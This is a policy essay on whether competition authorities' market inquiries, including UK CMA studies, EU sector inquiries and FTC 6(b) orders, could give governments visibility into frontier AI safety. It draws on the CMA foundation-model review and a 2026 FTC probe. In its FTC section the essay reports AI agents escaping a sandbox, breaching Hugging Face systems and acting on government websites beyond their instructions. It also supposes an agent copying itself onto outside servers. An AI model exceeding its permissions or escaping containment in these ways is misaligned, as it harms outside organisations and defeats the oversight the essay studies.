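# Market inquiries by competition authorities as a model for overseeing frontier AI

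## What competition inquiries are and what overseers of frontier AI need to know

A competition authority is a public body that enforces competition law, and often consumer law as well. The UK has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United States has the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and the European Union has the European Commission. Much of their work resembles a prosecutor's. They pursue companies that fix prices with rivals or abuse a dominant position, and they can oppose mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. But they also study whole markets, which prosecutors rarely do. They question the companies in a market and write up how it works, without first accusing any of them of breaking the law.

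Governments have a similar need with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few developers make these models, and they know far more than any government about what the models can do and how they fail. Market inquiries are one existing way for a state to get information from companies before anyone has a case against them. Whether inquiries would work for the risks of frontier AI depends on how they operate and what an overseer needs to find out.

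### Why authorities study markets

A market can serve its customers badly without any firm breaking the law. Suppose three firms sell the same kind of product, and buyers struggle to compare their offers. Prices may stay high even though each firm sets its own price lawfully and independently. There is nobody to prosecute, but someone still has to find out why prices are high and whether anything would bring them down.

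The OECD's *Market studies and other market analysis tools for competition authorities*, a comparison of practice across countries, describes market studies as a way to examine a sector whether or not any one firm has done wrong. The OECD notes that some obstacles to competition lie in the structure of a market, in barriers that keep new firms out, or in weaknesses on the buyers' side. The ICN, an international network of competition agencies, also lists poor information and government intervention among the usual reasons for a study. Recent British inquiries have covered petrol, infant formula and vets.

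Authorities also study markets they do not yet understand. In a 2025 compendium on digital markets, the G7 competition authorities reported that some of them had used consultations and market studies to learn about emerging risks, and that the French and Japanese authorities had each published work on generative AI. These were mostly risks to competition, such as a few firms controlling the data or computing power that everyone else needs, but the tools interest people who worry about AI safety because authorities use them to examine markets that are still taking shape.

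The OECD found that most authorities can conduct such studies and compel companies to answer. It also found that some authorities make most of their information requests voluntary, even where the law would let them require a response.

### Four tools

The names are confusing because each legal system has its own. A UK "market investigation", for instance, is not an investigation of a suspected company. The table compares four tools, using the CMA's guidance on its markets work (2026), a European Commission note for an OECD meeting (*Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities*, European Union, 2025), and the FTC's overview of its own powers (2025).

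| Tool | Whom the authority may question | Must they answer? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK market study | Any person, for documents or testimony; any business, for forecasts, estimates and other information | Yes; the CMA can impose penalties | Advice, recommendations, promises that companies offer and the CMA accepts, or a market investigation |
| UK market investigation | The same people and businesses | Yes; the same penalties | Binding orders on companies, accepted promises, recommendations |
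| EU sector inquiry | Companies and industry associations; officials may also inspect business premises | Yes, within limits such as the privilege against self-incrimination; the Commission can fine | A report, separate cases against particular companies, new rules or legislation |
| US 6(b) study | Businesses, with exceptions such as banks | Yes; the FTC can go to court, and penalties then run by the day | A report, or a separate enforcement case if the FTC has reason to believe that a company broke the law |

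In a UK market study, the CMA has up to 12 months to examine whether something about the supply of a good or service harms consumers, and how to fix it. Under the *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 174* (2002), it can compel evidence once it has published a formal notice that a study has begun. Market studies were informal until Parliament added this power in 2013, according to the CMA's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025). The CMA can still conduct an informal market review, which has no time limit and relies on voluntary answers, although supplying false or misleading information is an offence. In 2023 it used a market review to examine foundation models (large AI models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses).

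A UK market investigation goes deeper and lasts longer, up to 18 months with a possible six-month extension. Unlike the other tools in the table, it can end with the CMA ordering companies to change how they behave, or even to sell part of their business, without finding that any of them broke the law. The CMA therefore prefers to open one only when it has a clear idea of the problem and reasonably expects to need an order to solve it.

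Britain may soon merge its market studies and market investigations. In January 2026 the government consulted on replacing both with a single-phase review, as the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records. In May it included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026). Under the proposal the CMA would look for harm to consumers, rather than harm to competition as it does now in a market investigation. Ashurst's *CMA publishes revised markets regime guidance* (2026) notes that this could broaden the tool's scope.

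The European Commission conducts sector inquiries under Article 17 of EU Regulation 1/2003. It carried out only seven between May 2004 and late 2025, on subjects from energy to internet-connected consumer devices, and they typically last 18 to 24 months. To open one, the Commission needs objective signs that competition in the sector may be restricted, but it doesn't need evidence against a particular company. It can also search companies without warning. It opened its 2008 pharmaceuticals inquiry with surprise inspections because it feared that companies would conceal or destroy sensitive documents if it wrote to them first.

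The Commission cannot impose remedies through a sector inquiry. It can open separate cases against companies, as it did after the energy, pharmaceutical and e-commerce inquiries, or propose legislation. Early findings from the e-commerce inquiry contributed to an EU regulation on geo-blocking, the practice of blocking or redirecting online customers based on where they live.

The American tool is named after Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A 6(b) order requires a company to file a written report answering the FTC's questions about its organisation, conduct, practices and management. The FTC may issue these orders for a wide-ranging study with no specific law enforcement purpose. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. If it doesn't answer, the FTC sends a notice of default, and after 30 days the company becomes liable for a daily penalty. When the study ends, the FTC can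 publish parts of what it has learned and recommend new laws to Congress under Section 6(f), as published on govinfo.

A 6(b) order is different from a civil investigative demand, which the press often calls a civil subpoena. The FTC can use either to compel written answers, but with a civil investigative demand it can also obtain existing documents and oral testimony. The FTC issues civil investigative demands when it is investigating possible lawbreaking, so a company that receives one has reason to think about its defence. A 6(b) order doesn't imply such suspicion, and a company may receive one only because of its size.

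All four tools let an authority ask several rivals the same questions at once. One company's figure for how often something goes wrong is hard to judge on its own, but with answers from five companies, an official can see which is the outlier and which don't keep count.

### What an overseer of frontier AI would want to know

Overseers of frontier AI and competition authorities worry about different things. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) examined highly capable foundation models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include models that let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, have offensive cyber abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, or evade human control through deception. They argued that such abilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. If they are right, an official cannot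 infer what a model can do from its size or intended use, so someone has to test it and the official has to learn the results.

This is the idea behind regulatory visibility, a government's ability to see enough of how companies develop and use AI to decide what to regulate and how. Anderljung and colleagues made visibility one of three building blocks of regulation, together with safety standards and ways to make developers comply with them. They suggested achieving it through disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection. A year later, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed what developers could report and to whom. Four kinds of information matter most for anticipating harm.

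One thing overseers need to know is what a developer has found in testing. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and hire outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the results of both, along with any evidence that a model can deceive people, help to develop weapons or make long-term plans. Outsiders can also test a released model, and they can test it thoroughly if the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download. But they cannot repeat tests on a version that the developer never released, and they do not learn which tests the developer ran and chose not to publish.

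An overseer would also ask about safeguards, including the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the monitoring that catches people who get round the refusals, and the security that protects the model from theft. A company can describe all of these favorably in a public document. Kolt and colleagues ask for the circumstances in which a company's internal procedures did not work or the company did not adopt them, which are harder to find in such documents.

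Overseers also need to know about incidents. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, a public database of AI incidents already held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from systems in use. Near misses were absent because they leave no victim to complain. When an engineer stops a system just before it does something destructive, the only people who know may be colleagues in the same building. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time.

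A company's internal use of unreleased models is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. A developer can use a new model for its own software and research before any customer sees it. If the model behaves badly there, no user can report it and no outside researcher can reproduce it. Kolt and colleagues do not list internal use separately. The closest item on their list is information about current and upcoming training runs, which they would share only with governments because it is commercially sensitive. A government that waits for the product launch would learn about earlier internal use only afterwards, if at all.

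Developers publish part of this in technical reports on many of their models, and some have given governments early access for testing. But in each case the company chooses what to disclose, and outsiders have trouble seeing what is missing. Kolt and colleagues describe the result as an information deficit between industry and government. They cite the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of regulators caught off guard. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

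Several of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Kolt did his work on the later paper at Google DeepMind. They had a professional interest in how any reporting scheme would turn out, but they were also well placed to know how much outsiders miss. Their acceptance that the gap exists makes it easier to believe in, but is less useful for deciding how to close it. Kolt and colleagues rely a good deal on incentives, proposing that only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. A developer with something embarrassing to report might decide that it can do without the others' information.

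They also name the FTC, which enforces competition law, among the American bodies that might receive such reports, so giving competition authorities a role in AI safety would be a small step.

### The argument for borrowing the tools

Governments could use market inquiries to oversee frontier AI in two ways. A competition authority could itself question AI developers about safety, or a legislature could give a different body the same kind of powers. Either way, the argument needs all six of its premises to hold, though a false premise would weaken it in different ways depending on which one it was.

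1. **The evidence sits with the companies.** Developers hold test results, incident records and knowledge of unreleased models that a government cannot get elsewhere. Where independent testers or public sources can supply the same facts, there is less reason to trouble the companies.

2. **The companies will not volunteer all of it.** They may fear rivals, lawsuits or bad publicity. Even a willing company can have its hands tied: the OECD notes that a promise of confidentiality to someone else may prevent a firm from answering a voluntary request. If companies would in fact hand over everything relevant when asked, a voluntary review would be enough.

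3. **An inquiry can compel the evidence without suspicion of wrongdoing.** This has to hold for questions about safety as well as for questions about prices and market shares. A power to compel answers about competition may not stretch to a model's ability to help make a weapon, and in that case a legislature would have to extend it.

4. **The agency can check the answers and understand them.** Officials need some way to notice a false or selective answer, and enough technical skill to judge a true one. Competition authorities have long experience with accounts, contracts and board papers. For unfamiliar subjects they can bring in outsiders, and the CMA sometimes appoints a panel of experts. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence among the qualities that any government recipient needs, and expect it to take significant time and talent to build.

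5. **The evidence arrives in time.** An accurate account of a model's dangers has to reach someone while that person can still act on it. The relevant deadline might be the model's release, its first use inside the company or the start of training for its successor, and these can be many months apart.

6. **Something useful follows.** An authority might issue a binding order, pass evidence to prosecutors, order further tests or persuade a legislature to change the law. Questions and publicity can sometimes be enough by themselves: after its e-commerce inquiry the European Commission publicly welcomed changes that several companies had made to their commercial practices. But somebody has to do something differently because of the inquiry, or the only gain is a better-informed file.

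## Inquiry without suspicion of wrongdoing

The case for borrowing these tools depends heavily on an authority's ability to question the companies in a sector even when it has no grounds to think that any of them committed an offence. Whether the companies have to answer, and what happens if the answers incriminate one of them, are separate questions.

The power to open an inquiry without suspecting wrongdoing would let officials ask about near misses in frontier AI. If a model tries to break out of a test environment and fails, a prosecutor may have no offence to investigate.

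### What an authority needs before it can ask

The American 6(b) order has the lowest threshold for use. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 46), the FTC can require reports from one company or a whole class of them, annually if it chooses, without first showing that anything is wrong. In principle, it could require every large AI developer to report failed safety tests each year, even if it had received no complaints. A commissioner must sign each order under a Commission resolution, which prevents staff from issuing orders on their own but doesn't test the evidence.

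British law has more steps. Section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) the continuing job of obtaining information and keeping it under review, and lets it commission research. The CMA needs no suspicion of wrongdoing to do this, but it can't make anyone answer. To compel answers, it first has to publish a market study notice under section 130A. The study can cover bad effects on consumers that a market has or "may have", which is useful for AI because it lets the CMA study a harm that hasn't happened yet.

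The European Commission needs objective signs before it opens a sector inquiry. Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003 lists the trend of trade between member states and rigid prices as such signs, and also allows other circumstances to count.

Under *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 131* (2002), the CMA can open a UK market investigation only if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting that some feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The feature can be the structure of the market, the conduct of sellers or the conduct of their customers. Conduct includes a failure to act, and it need not be intentional. Because the suspicion is about the market, a company can be the focus of an investigation for something it did lawfully and by accident.

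None of these thresholds is very high. The subject matter is a harder problem for anyone who wants to ask about AI safety, because EU sector inquiries and UK market investigations are both about competition. If five developers competed fiercely and fairly, and all cut back on testing to release sooner, the public might well think the market was failing, but the CMA would struggle to find a feature that restricts competition. The proposed British review, which focuses on harm to consumers, would help here.

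A market study fits better, because a dangerous product can harm the people who use it. But a model that a developer uses only internally isn't obviously supplied to anybody. Section 6(b) covers the most, because a developer's testing, monitoring and internal use of a model are all "conduct" or "practices" in the ordinary sense of those words.

Enforcement begins with a possible violation. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* requires each FTC civil investigative demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. The FTC can send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may have relevant documents or information, even without evidence that the recipient did anything wrong. It must meet a stricter test, reason to believe that someone broke the law, only when it starts a case.

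American officials who want information early can get it through a study or an investigation, depending mainly on their purpose. Congress requires the FTC to follow the rules for civil investigative demands when it uses its Section 6 powers to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency can't avoid those rules by calling a consumer protection investigation a study.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

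The FTC has sent 6(b) orders to AI companies before, but in 2026 it opened an enforcement investigation to examine the safety of their products. The investigation overlapped with a series of alarming incidents, so the order of events matters for judging whether the FTC was acting on harm it already knew about.

The incidents involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed cases in which their agents had gone beyond human instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In the most prominent case, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and compromised parts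 of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) also recounts a 26 September report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them new to the public.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that, during evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The Trump administration called this use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and fix them.

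The FTC's investigation appears to predate all of this news. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dated the launch to the summer. The Associated Press repeated a New York Post claim that the investigation had been under way for months, while Walker said weeks. But Walker placed the start before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, placed it before the OpenAI model went rogue. If these accounts are right, the FTC opened the investigation in June or the first three weeks of July.

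So neither public news of the Hugging Face breach nor the later revelations can have been the original reason for the investigation. The FTC declined to say more, and it remains unclear what first prompted the investigation. An enforcement agency can evidently start work on AI safety before a scandal breaks, but the FTC sent no publicly known compulsory demand until 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

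The investigation became public on 30 September, when the New York Post reported it and the FTC confirmed it. The day before, leading AI companies had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves. The FTC normally keeps investigations secret until it files a complaint, though it can identify one when it thinks the public interest warrants it. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

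Capelouto and Gold list METR among the organisations under investigation. METR could receive a demand simply because an evaluator's files are an obvious place to look for evidence of what a developer knew about its model, even though METR only evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities and doesn't sell a rival chatbot. However, developers may share less with outside evaluators if they expect a government lawyer to read the correspondence.

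The FTC sent its first known demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and records of company privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later.

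The legal basis was the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In the FTC's overview of its powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

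An unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers does not clearly fit these definitions, because no consumer bought it and the immediate victim is a business. The FTC might find it easier to show that a company told customers its products were safe when its own records showed otherwise, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. Such a case would collect a good deal of safety evidence, but the aim would be to prove what the company promised and what its managers knew at the time. An official trying to prevent another escape needs to know how the model got out and whether other developers use the same kind of sandbox.

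On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites an FTC spokesperson as saying that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, without naming them. That day, Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors ahead of one of the largest stock market listings in history. It had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. As of early December 2026, the testimony demands appear to be the latest public step, and there is no sign of a complaint or a settlement.

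### One question asked two ways

Suppose the FTC tells a developer to list every safety incident since January. The developer's internal log has 300 entries. In four, a model got into someone else's computer system. In 60, a model tried something similar and a safeguard stopped it. The rest are odd behaviours that an engineer noted and nobody followed up.

In principle, an investigation would produce a fuller list than a study. The developer would have to answer a civil investigative demand under oath, and a responsible person would have to certify that the company had submitted all the information it had. With a 6(b) order, the FTC can choose whether to require an oath. In an investigation, the FTC can also obtain the log itself and question the engineer who wrote it, whereas a study gives it only the company's written account. If the engineer refuses to answer for fear of self-incrimination,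 the FTC can seek to compel the testimony under a federal immunity statute.

In a study, the developer would still have its lawyers read the order, and they would worry about trade secrets and the amount of work. But the FTC would not have alleged any violation, and rivals would be answering the same question, so the developer would have little to gain from disputing what counts as an "incident". It might even hope that a long list of incidents would show how carefully it keeps records.

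In an investigation, the FTC's demand would describe the possible violation, perhaps that the company misled customers about safety. Each of the 60 near misses would then look like evidence that the company knew of a weakness while it advertised its safeguards. A cautious lawyer might argue that "incident" means only an event that affected someone outside the company, and so give the FTC four entries.

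The procedure lets that lawyer contest the FTC's demand. The FTC has to frame its questions "with definiteness and certainty", and the company can state an objection in place of an answer. The company normally has up to 20 days to petition the FTC to change or cancel the demand, which pauses the deadline for the disputed part while the FTC considers the petition. JD Supra's guide for companies, *The art of responding to an FTC CID*, covers defence strategies that narrow the scope of an investigation and minimise exposure to liability. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) advises companies to send written advocacy along with their documents to "properly frame the materials".

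Some defence advice favours candour. An article in Antitrust magazine (2017) noted that the FTC's staff both uncover the facts and decide whether to recommend a case. A company that persuades them early can avoid a long and expensive fight, but it often has to be forthcoming to do so. This gives a company good reason to be candid if it thinks its record is defensible, but less reason if its log would shock the staff, and an overseer most needs to hear from companies in that second position.

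The FTC would also use the two lists differently. After a study, it could compare developers and publish what it learned, leaving out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It could report, for example, that the same type of safeguard had failed at three companies. After an investigation, it could file a complaint or negotiate a settlement, in which the company accepts an order without admitting liability. The public might then learn a lot about one company's failures but very little about whether its rivals had the same ones.

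A study would not remove the risk of liability, because others besides the FTC might sue. Axios published its report on the tens of thousands of potential incidents on 26 September. Two days later, according to Walker, Florida's attorney general cited it when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The next day, a public interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. Any developer that saw this would expect its opponents to use a published study in the same way, whatever the FTC intended.

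A study would probably produce a longer list than an investigation, but a less well-documented one. This judgement is based on incentives, because measuring the difference would require asking the same company the same question both ways. For anticipating harm, the longer list seems more valuable at the start. The 60 near misses show which safeguards are under strain, and officials can't demand documents about near misses they have never heard of.

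### When a study leads to a case

A sceptical company lawyer would say that this distinction is mostly presentation. An authority that begins without suspicion can come to suspect wrongdoing from the answers it receives, and several of the European Commission's sector inquiries led to cases. In the United States, Section 6(f) lets the FTC share confidential answers with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Under Section 6(k), it can pass evidence of a possible crime to the Attorney General. A prudent lawyer would therefore treat a 6(b) order much like a civil investigative demand, and most of the gain in candour would disappear.

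The objection is right about the law but probably overstates the effect, because a possible case some years away is a smaller threat than a demand that already describes the violation. The prospect of enforcement is also useful, since a company that expects no consequences may take little care over its answers. But if the aim is to hear about near misses, companies need some protection for what they report, as well as an assurance that they are not under suspicion.

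Congress has provided such protection before, in the same section of the FTC Act. In 1980 it restricted the use of line-of-business data, which the FTC collected from companies about their separate areas of business. Only designated, sworn FTC staff may examine an individual company's report, and they may use the information only for statistics. They can't identify the company to the public or to another federal agency. The FTC can still bring cases, but its enforcers must gather their evidence through ordinary procedures. A legislature could restrict the use of incident reports from AI developers in the same way.

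Such confidentiality would be riskier for incident reports than for business statistics. Suppose a developer reported that one of its agents had copied itself onto outside servers and might still be running there. Under a rule like the one from 1980, the officials who read the report couldn't tell the government's cybersecurity staff which company to call. An AI version would need an exception for continuing danger, and the legislature would have to decide who could invoke it. If the exception covered every serious incident, developers' lawyers would again argue about which incidents count as serious.

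## Cooperation: the UK review of foundation models

An authority can also simply ask companies to help, as the CMA did in 2023 when it reviewed the market for foundation models. The CMA had not accused any company of wrongdoing, and companies did not have to answer, so the review is a fair test of how much a capable agency can learn about AI developers by asking.

### How the CMA asked

The CMA started early, launching its review on 4 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. According to a press notice from the CMA (2023), it had already identified foundation models in a 2022 scan of important future technologies. It invited responses by 2 June and published its report on 18 September. In between, it heard from more than 70 participants, including developers, businesses that use the models, consumer and industry groups, and academics. Hayter (2023), a senior director at the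 CMA, told a House of Lords committee that 15 to 20 people had worked on the review, equivalent to about 10 full-time staff over four months.

The launch document and the September report share a title, *AI Foundation Models* (2023). In the launch document, the CMA said it would draw on existing research, hold meetings and send "short information requests" to developers, suppliers, customers and investors. It cited no power to compel answers and no penalty for ignoring a request. The CMA can't compel evidence without a market study notice, and its web page for the review doesn't list one.

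So every answer was voluntary, and a company that stayed silent faced no penalty.

The CMA also warned participants that it might use their information under its competition or consumer powers, or share it with other regulators. A company that volunteered a damaging fact would therefore face much the same risk of a later case as one that disclosed it under a compulsory order, but its managers could not tell shareholders that the law required the disclosure.

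### A map and a list of open questions

Much of the CMA's September report describes how companies make and sell foundation models. Developers need computing power, data, expertise and money. They train a model, often adapt it to particular tasks, and put it into their own products or let other businesses build on it. Some companies work at nearly every stage. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, trains models and puts them into its products. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. A competition authority cares about these links because a company that controls an input can withhold it from rivals.

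The CMA listed 160 models from about 50 organisations and collaborations. Of these, 68 were available to anyone, 31 were available on limited terms, such as through a developer's online interface, 60 were kept private by their developers, and one was unclassified. But the CMA found no systematic information on usage, user numbers or revenue, so it couldn't tell which models led the market. This gap is surprising because market share is one of the first things a competition authority usually wants to know, and each developer could have supplied its own figures. The CMA did not explain whether companies had refused to provide them or it had not asked.

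The CMA declined to forecast how the market would develop. It set out 16 uncertainties, each of which could lead to a good or a worrying outcome. Six were about making models:

- whether developers will need data that others own
- whether models will keep getting larger
- whether a few general models will replace specialised ones
- whether a developer needs cutting-edge performance to compete
- whether large technology companies and early movers will keep an advantage
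- whether openly available models will remain a key part of the market

Another five were about competition among products that use the models, and the last five were about consumers. One of these was whether people will recognise false information from a chatbot.

The report ended by proposing seven principles for the industry, which Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models* lists as access to inputs, diversity of models, choice, flexibility to switch, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA then sought comments. Its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) describes meetings with more than 30 participants, a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities, and a final round with about 20 participants in 2024.

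The comments changed the principles only a little. SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* lists six final principles. Flexibility is no longer a separate one, because the CMA made the freedom to switch part of the principle of choice. The principles were not binding, so the CMA could only urge companies to follow them.

The CMA's view of the market changed more. Its *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update paper published on 11 April, said the sector was developing in ways that risked bad outcomes, and named three risks. Companies that control critical inputs might restrict access to them. Powerful companies might use their hold over existing products, such as phones or office software, to steer customers towards their own AI services. And partnerships between the leading companies might strengthen the market power they already had. The CMA had identified more than 90 partnerships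 and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or the chip designer Nvidia.

### What the companies added

The CMA tracked the partnerships using publicly available information, according to Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024), so its count did not require access to company files. The table shows where several of the review's findings came from.

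| What the CMA reported | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 160 models and how developers release them | Public research by Stanford University |
| Test scores of leading models | Figures that developers and others had published |
| OpenAI spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4 | A press report |
| More than 90 partnerships | Publicly available information |
| Cleaning up web data to match a search engine's index could cost tens of millions of dollars | One unnamed participant |
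| Larger companies tend to be "first in line" for computing power | Concerns that participants raised |
| How developers test and restrict their models | Developers' answers and their published policies |

Most of the hard figures were already public. The participants mainly explained which inputs were scarce, what smaller companies complained about and where informed people disagreed. For example, the CMA heard that feedback from users might be of limited value, because staff have to review it by hand before they can train a model on it. But one company with a large user base said it had not yet seen diminishing returns from such feedback. An official reading published papers could easily have missed this disagreement, which bears directly on whether early leaders will stay ahead.

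However, outsiders can't easily check evidence of this kind. The CMA usually attributed it to "one stakeholder" or "some stakeholders", which protected the participants but hid how much each stood to gain from the answer. When the evidence consists of unnamed companies' opinions, readers have to trust the agency's judgement of whom to believe. The CMA cited a research paper as well as participants' views when it concluded that data from the web might stop being enough to train better models, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright complained that it was unclear how the CMA had reached this conclusion.

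### Why safety was left out

In its launch document, the CMA listed subjects it did not propose to focus on. The first was artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work), together with wider issues of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The CMA also set aside copyright, privacy, the detailed supply of chips and effects on jobs. It said other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with these matters, and that safety and security were already receiving attention elsewhere.

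This was sensible for an agency with 10 full-time staff on the project and a legal remit covering competition and consumers. But the CMA did not name a body that would ask developers the questions it was leaving out. Government policy at the time was for existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields, and the first was "safety, security and robustness". When Hayter explained to the Lords committee how the CMA applied that principle, his example was a case about whether Amazon and Google were doing enough to stop fake reviews. A regulator can apply a safety principle conscientiously in its own field without ever checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

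The review still covered some safety questions as part of consumer protection. Developers told the CMA that they filtered harmful material out of training data, trained models to refuse requests that could lead to crimes, looked for weaknesses by attacking their own models, worked with outside evaluators and released some models in stages. One developer said that accidental leaks of models it had released only for research or non-commercial use had led to useful public scrutiny.

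These answers describe methods, but the CMA's account of testing doesn't include what the tests found or how often the safeguards failed. When it discussed whether companies had released products too soon, the CMA cited a news article reporting that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about strange responses from the chatbot in its Bing search engine. An overseer would want to see the warning itself and find out what Microsoft did about it.

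### What the same method would have found on safety

If the CMA had included the dangers of frontier models in its review and asked about them in the same way, it would probably have learned a good deal about safeguards in principle. Companies like to describe their precautions, and comparing several developers would have shown which of them used outside evaluators. The British government did ask leading developers for their safety policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and several published them.

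Test results would have been harder to get. A developer might have explained results that it had already published, but it had little reason to hand over worse ones. Hayter told the committee that it could be difficult to get enough information from companies about their AI systems, such as detailed descriptions of their training data. He was describing the CMA's work in general, so this may not have happened in the review. But a failed safety test is more embarrassing to disclose than training data, so companies would probably have been more reluctant to share it.

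The CMA would probably have learned least about near misses and the internal use of unreleased models. Hayter said it could be hard to get access to the interfaces through which software communicates with an AI system, especially those a company had built only for internal use. Public lists would not have filled the gap. Stanford's count had passed 330 models by March 2024, but the CMA noted that it covered only models in the public domain and that there might be private ones.

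The number of participants would also have helped less in a review of safeguards. In a competition review, an agency doesn't have to rely on the largest companies to admit problems. Start-ups that can't get computing power will say so, and customers who feel locked in will complain. Among 70 participants, several usually have both the knowledge and the motive to contradict a misleading answer. When a safeguard fails inside a laboratory, the other 69 probably don't know. Outside evaluators and former employees may know, but confidentiality agreements can stop them from volunteering the information.

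### What followed

The review led to action on competition. In April 2024 the CMA said it would use its merger review powers more, to find out which AI partnerships the merger rules covered. It had already begun looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI the previous December.

By March 2025 the CMA had reached decisions on five arrangements. It found that Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. Microsoft's hiring of staff from the developer Inflection did qualify, but the CMA cleared it. The CMA had warned in its update paper that some partnerships would fall outside the rules, and that companies might have designed some of them to do so. The voluntary review had helped the CMA decide which arrangements to examine, but could not extend its powers to act on them.

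The CMA had promised another update on foundation models for autumn 2024, but the timetable on its web page for the review ends with the technical report of 16 April 2024. The CMA says there that it continues to monitor AI markets and may publish further updates. In March 2026 it turned to AI agents, which its 2024 update paper had covered in one short paragraph, under "autonomous AI" and with the qualifier "if developed".

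This continued attention has some value in a fast-moving field, because an agency that has already met the developers and learned the vocabulary can start its next inquiry sooner. However, without a timetable, monitoring depends on the agency's other priorities, and developers have no fixed date by which they must report a change.

Other authorities have also begun with voluntary requests for information. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper on generative AI in October 2024, invited comments and followed it with a first report in June 2025. Like the CMA, it asked about access to chips and data, the bundling of AI with other products, and partnerships. It chose to invite comments first even though Article 40 of Japan's Antimonopoly Act allows it to order companies to supply information.

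### The argument over voluntary disclosure

Supporters of cooperation can point first to its speed. The CMA published a substantial report less than 20 weeks after launching its review, with a small team and no legal disputes over the scope of its questions. A compulsory inquiry on the same timetable would have needed precise questions on the first day. Few officials anywhere knew enough about foundation models in May 2023 to write them, and an open conversation is a good way to find out what to ask.

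They can also point to goodwill. The CMA credited "constructive and collaborative inputs" for making the review possible. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) called the approach "particularly welcome". But Open Loop is a programme run by Meta, one of the companies whose market power worried the CMA, so its approval may partly reflect how little the CMA demanded. Goodwill is also easier to keep when the questions are about the future of a market, and the CMA might have lost it by asking companies to report every occasion on which a model had got round its safeguards.

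The main objection is that companies choose what to disclose. They can answer each question truthfully and still leave a false impression by describing the tests that went well and omitting the ones that didn't. In a competition review, participants familiar with the company can correct this impression, but a safety review may have no such participants.

A related problem is that developers with poor records have the most reason to withhold information. This is also true in an investigation, but in a voluntary review they can decline to answer or send a few pages of general policy. If the agency published an average of the responses, the industry would look safer than it is.

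Developers sometimes volunteer bad news. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems, which went further than any developer's disclosures in the CMA's published account of testing. But a company that discloses an incident voluntarily also chooses when to do so and how much detail to give. OpenAI would have found it hard to keep its incident secret because another company had suffered the breach, but developers face no such pressure to disclose near misses.

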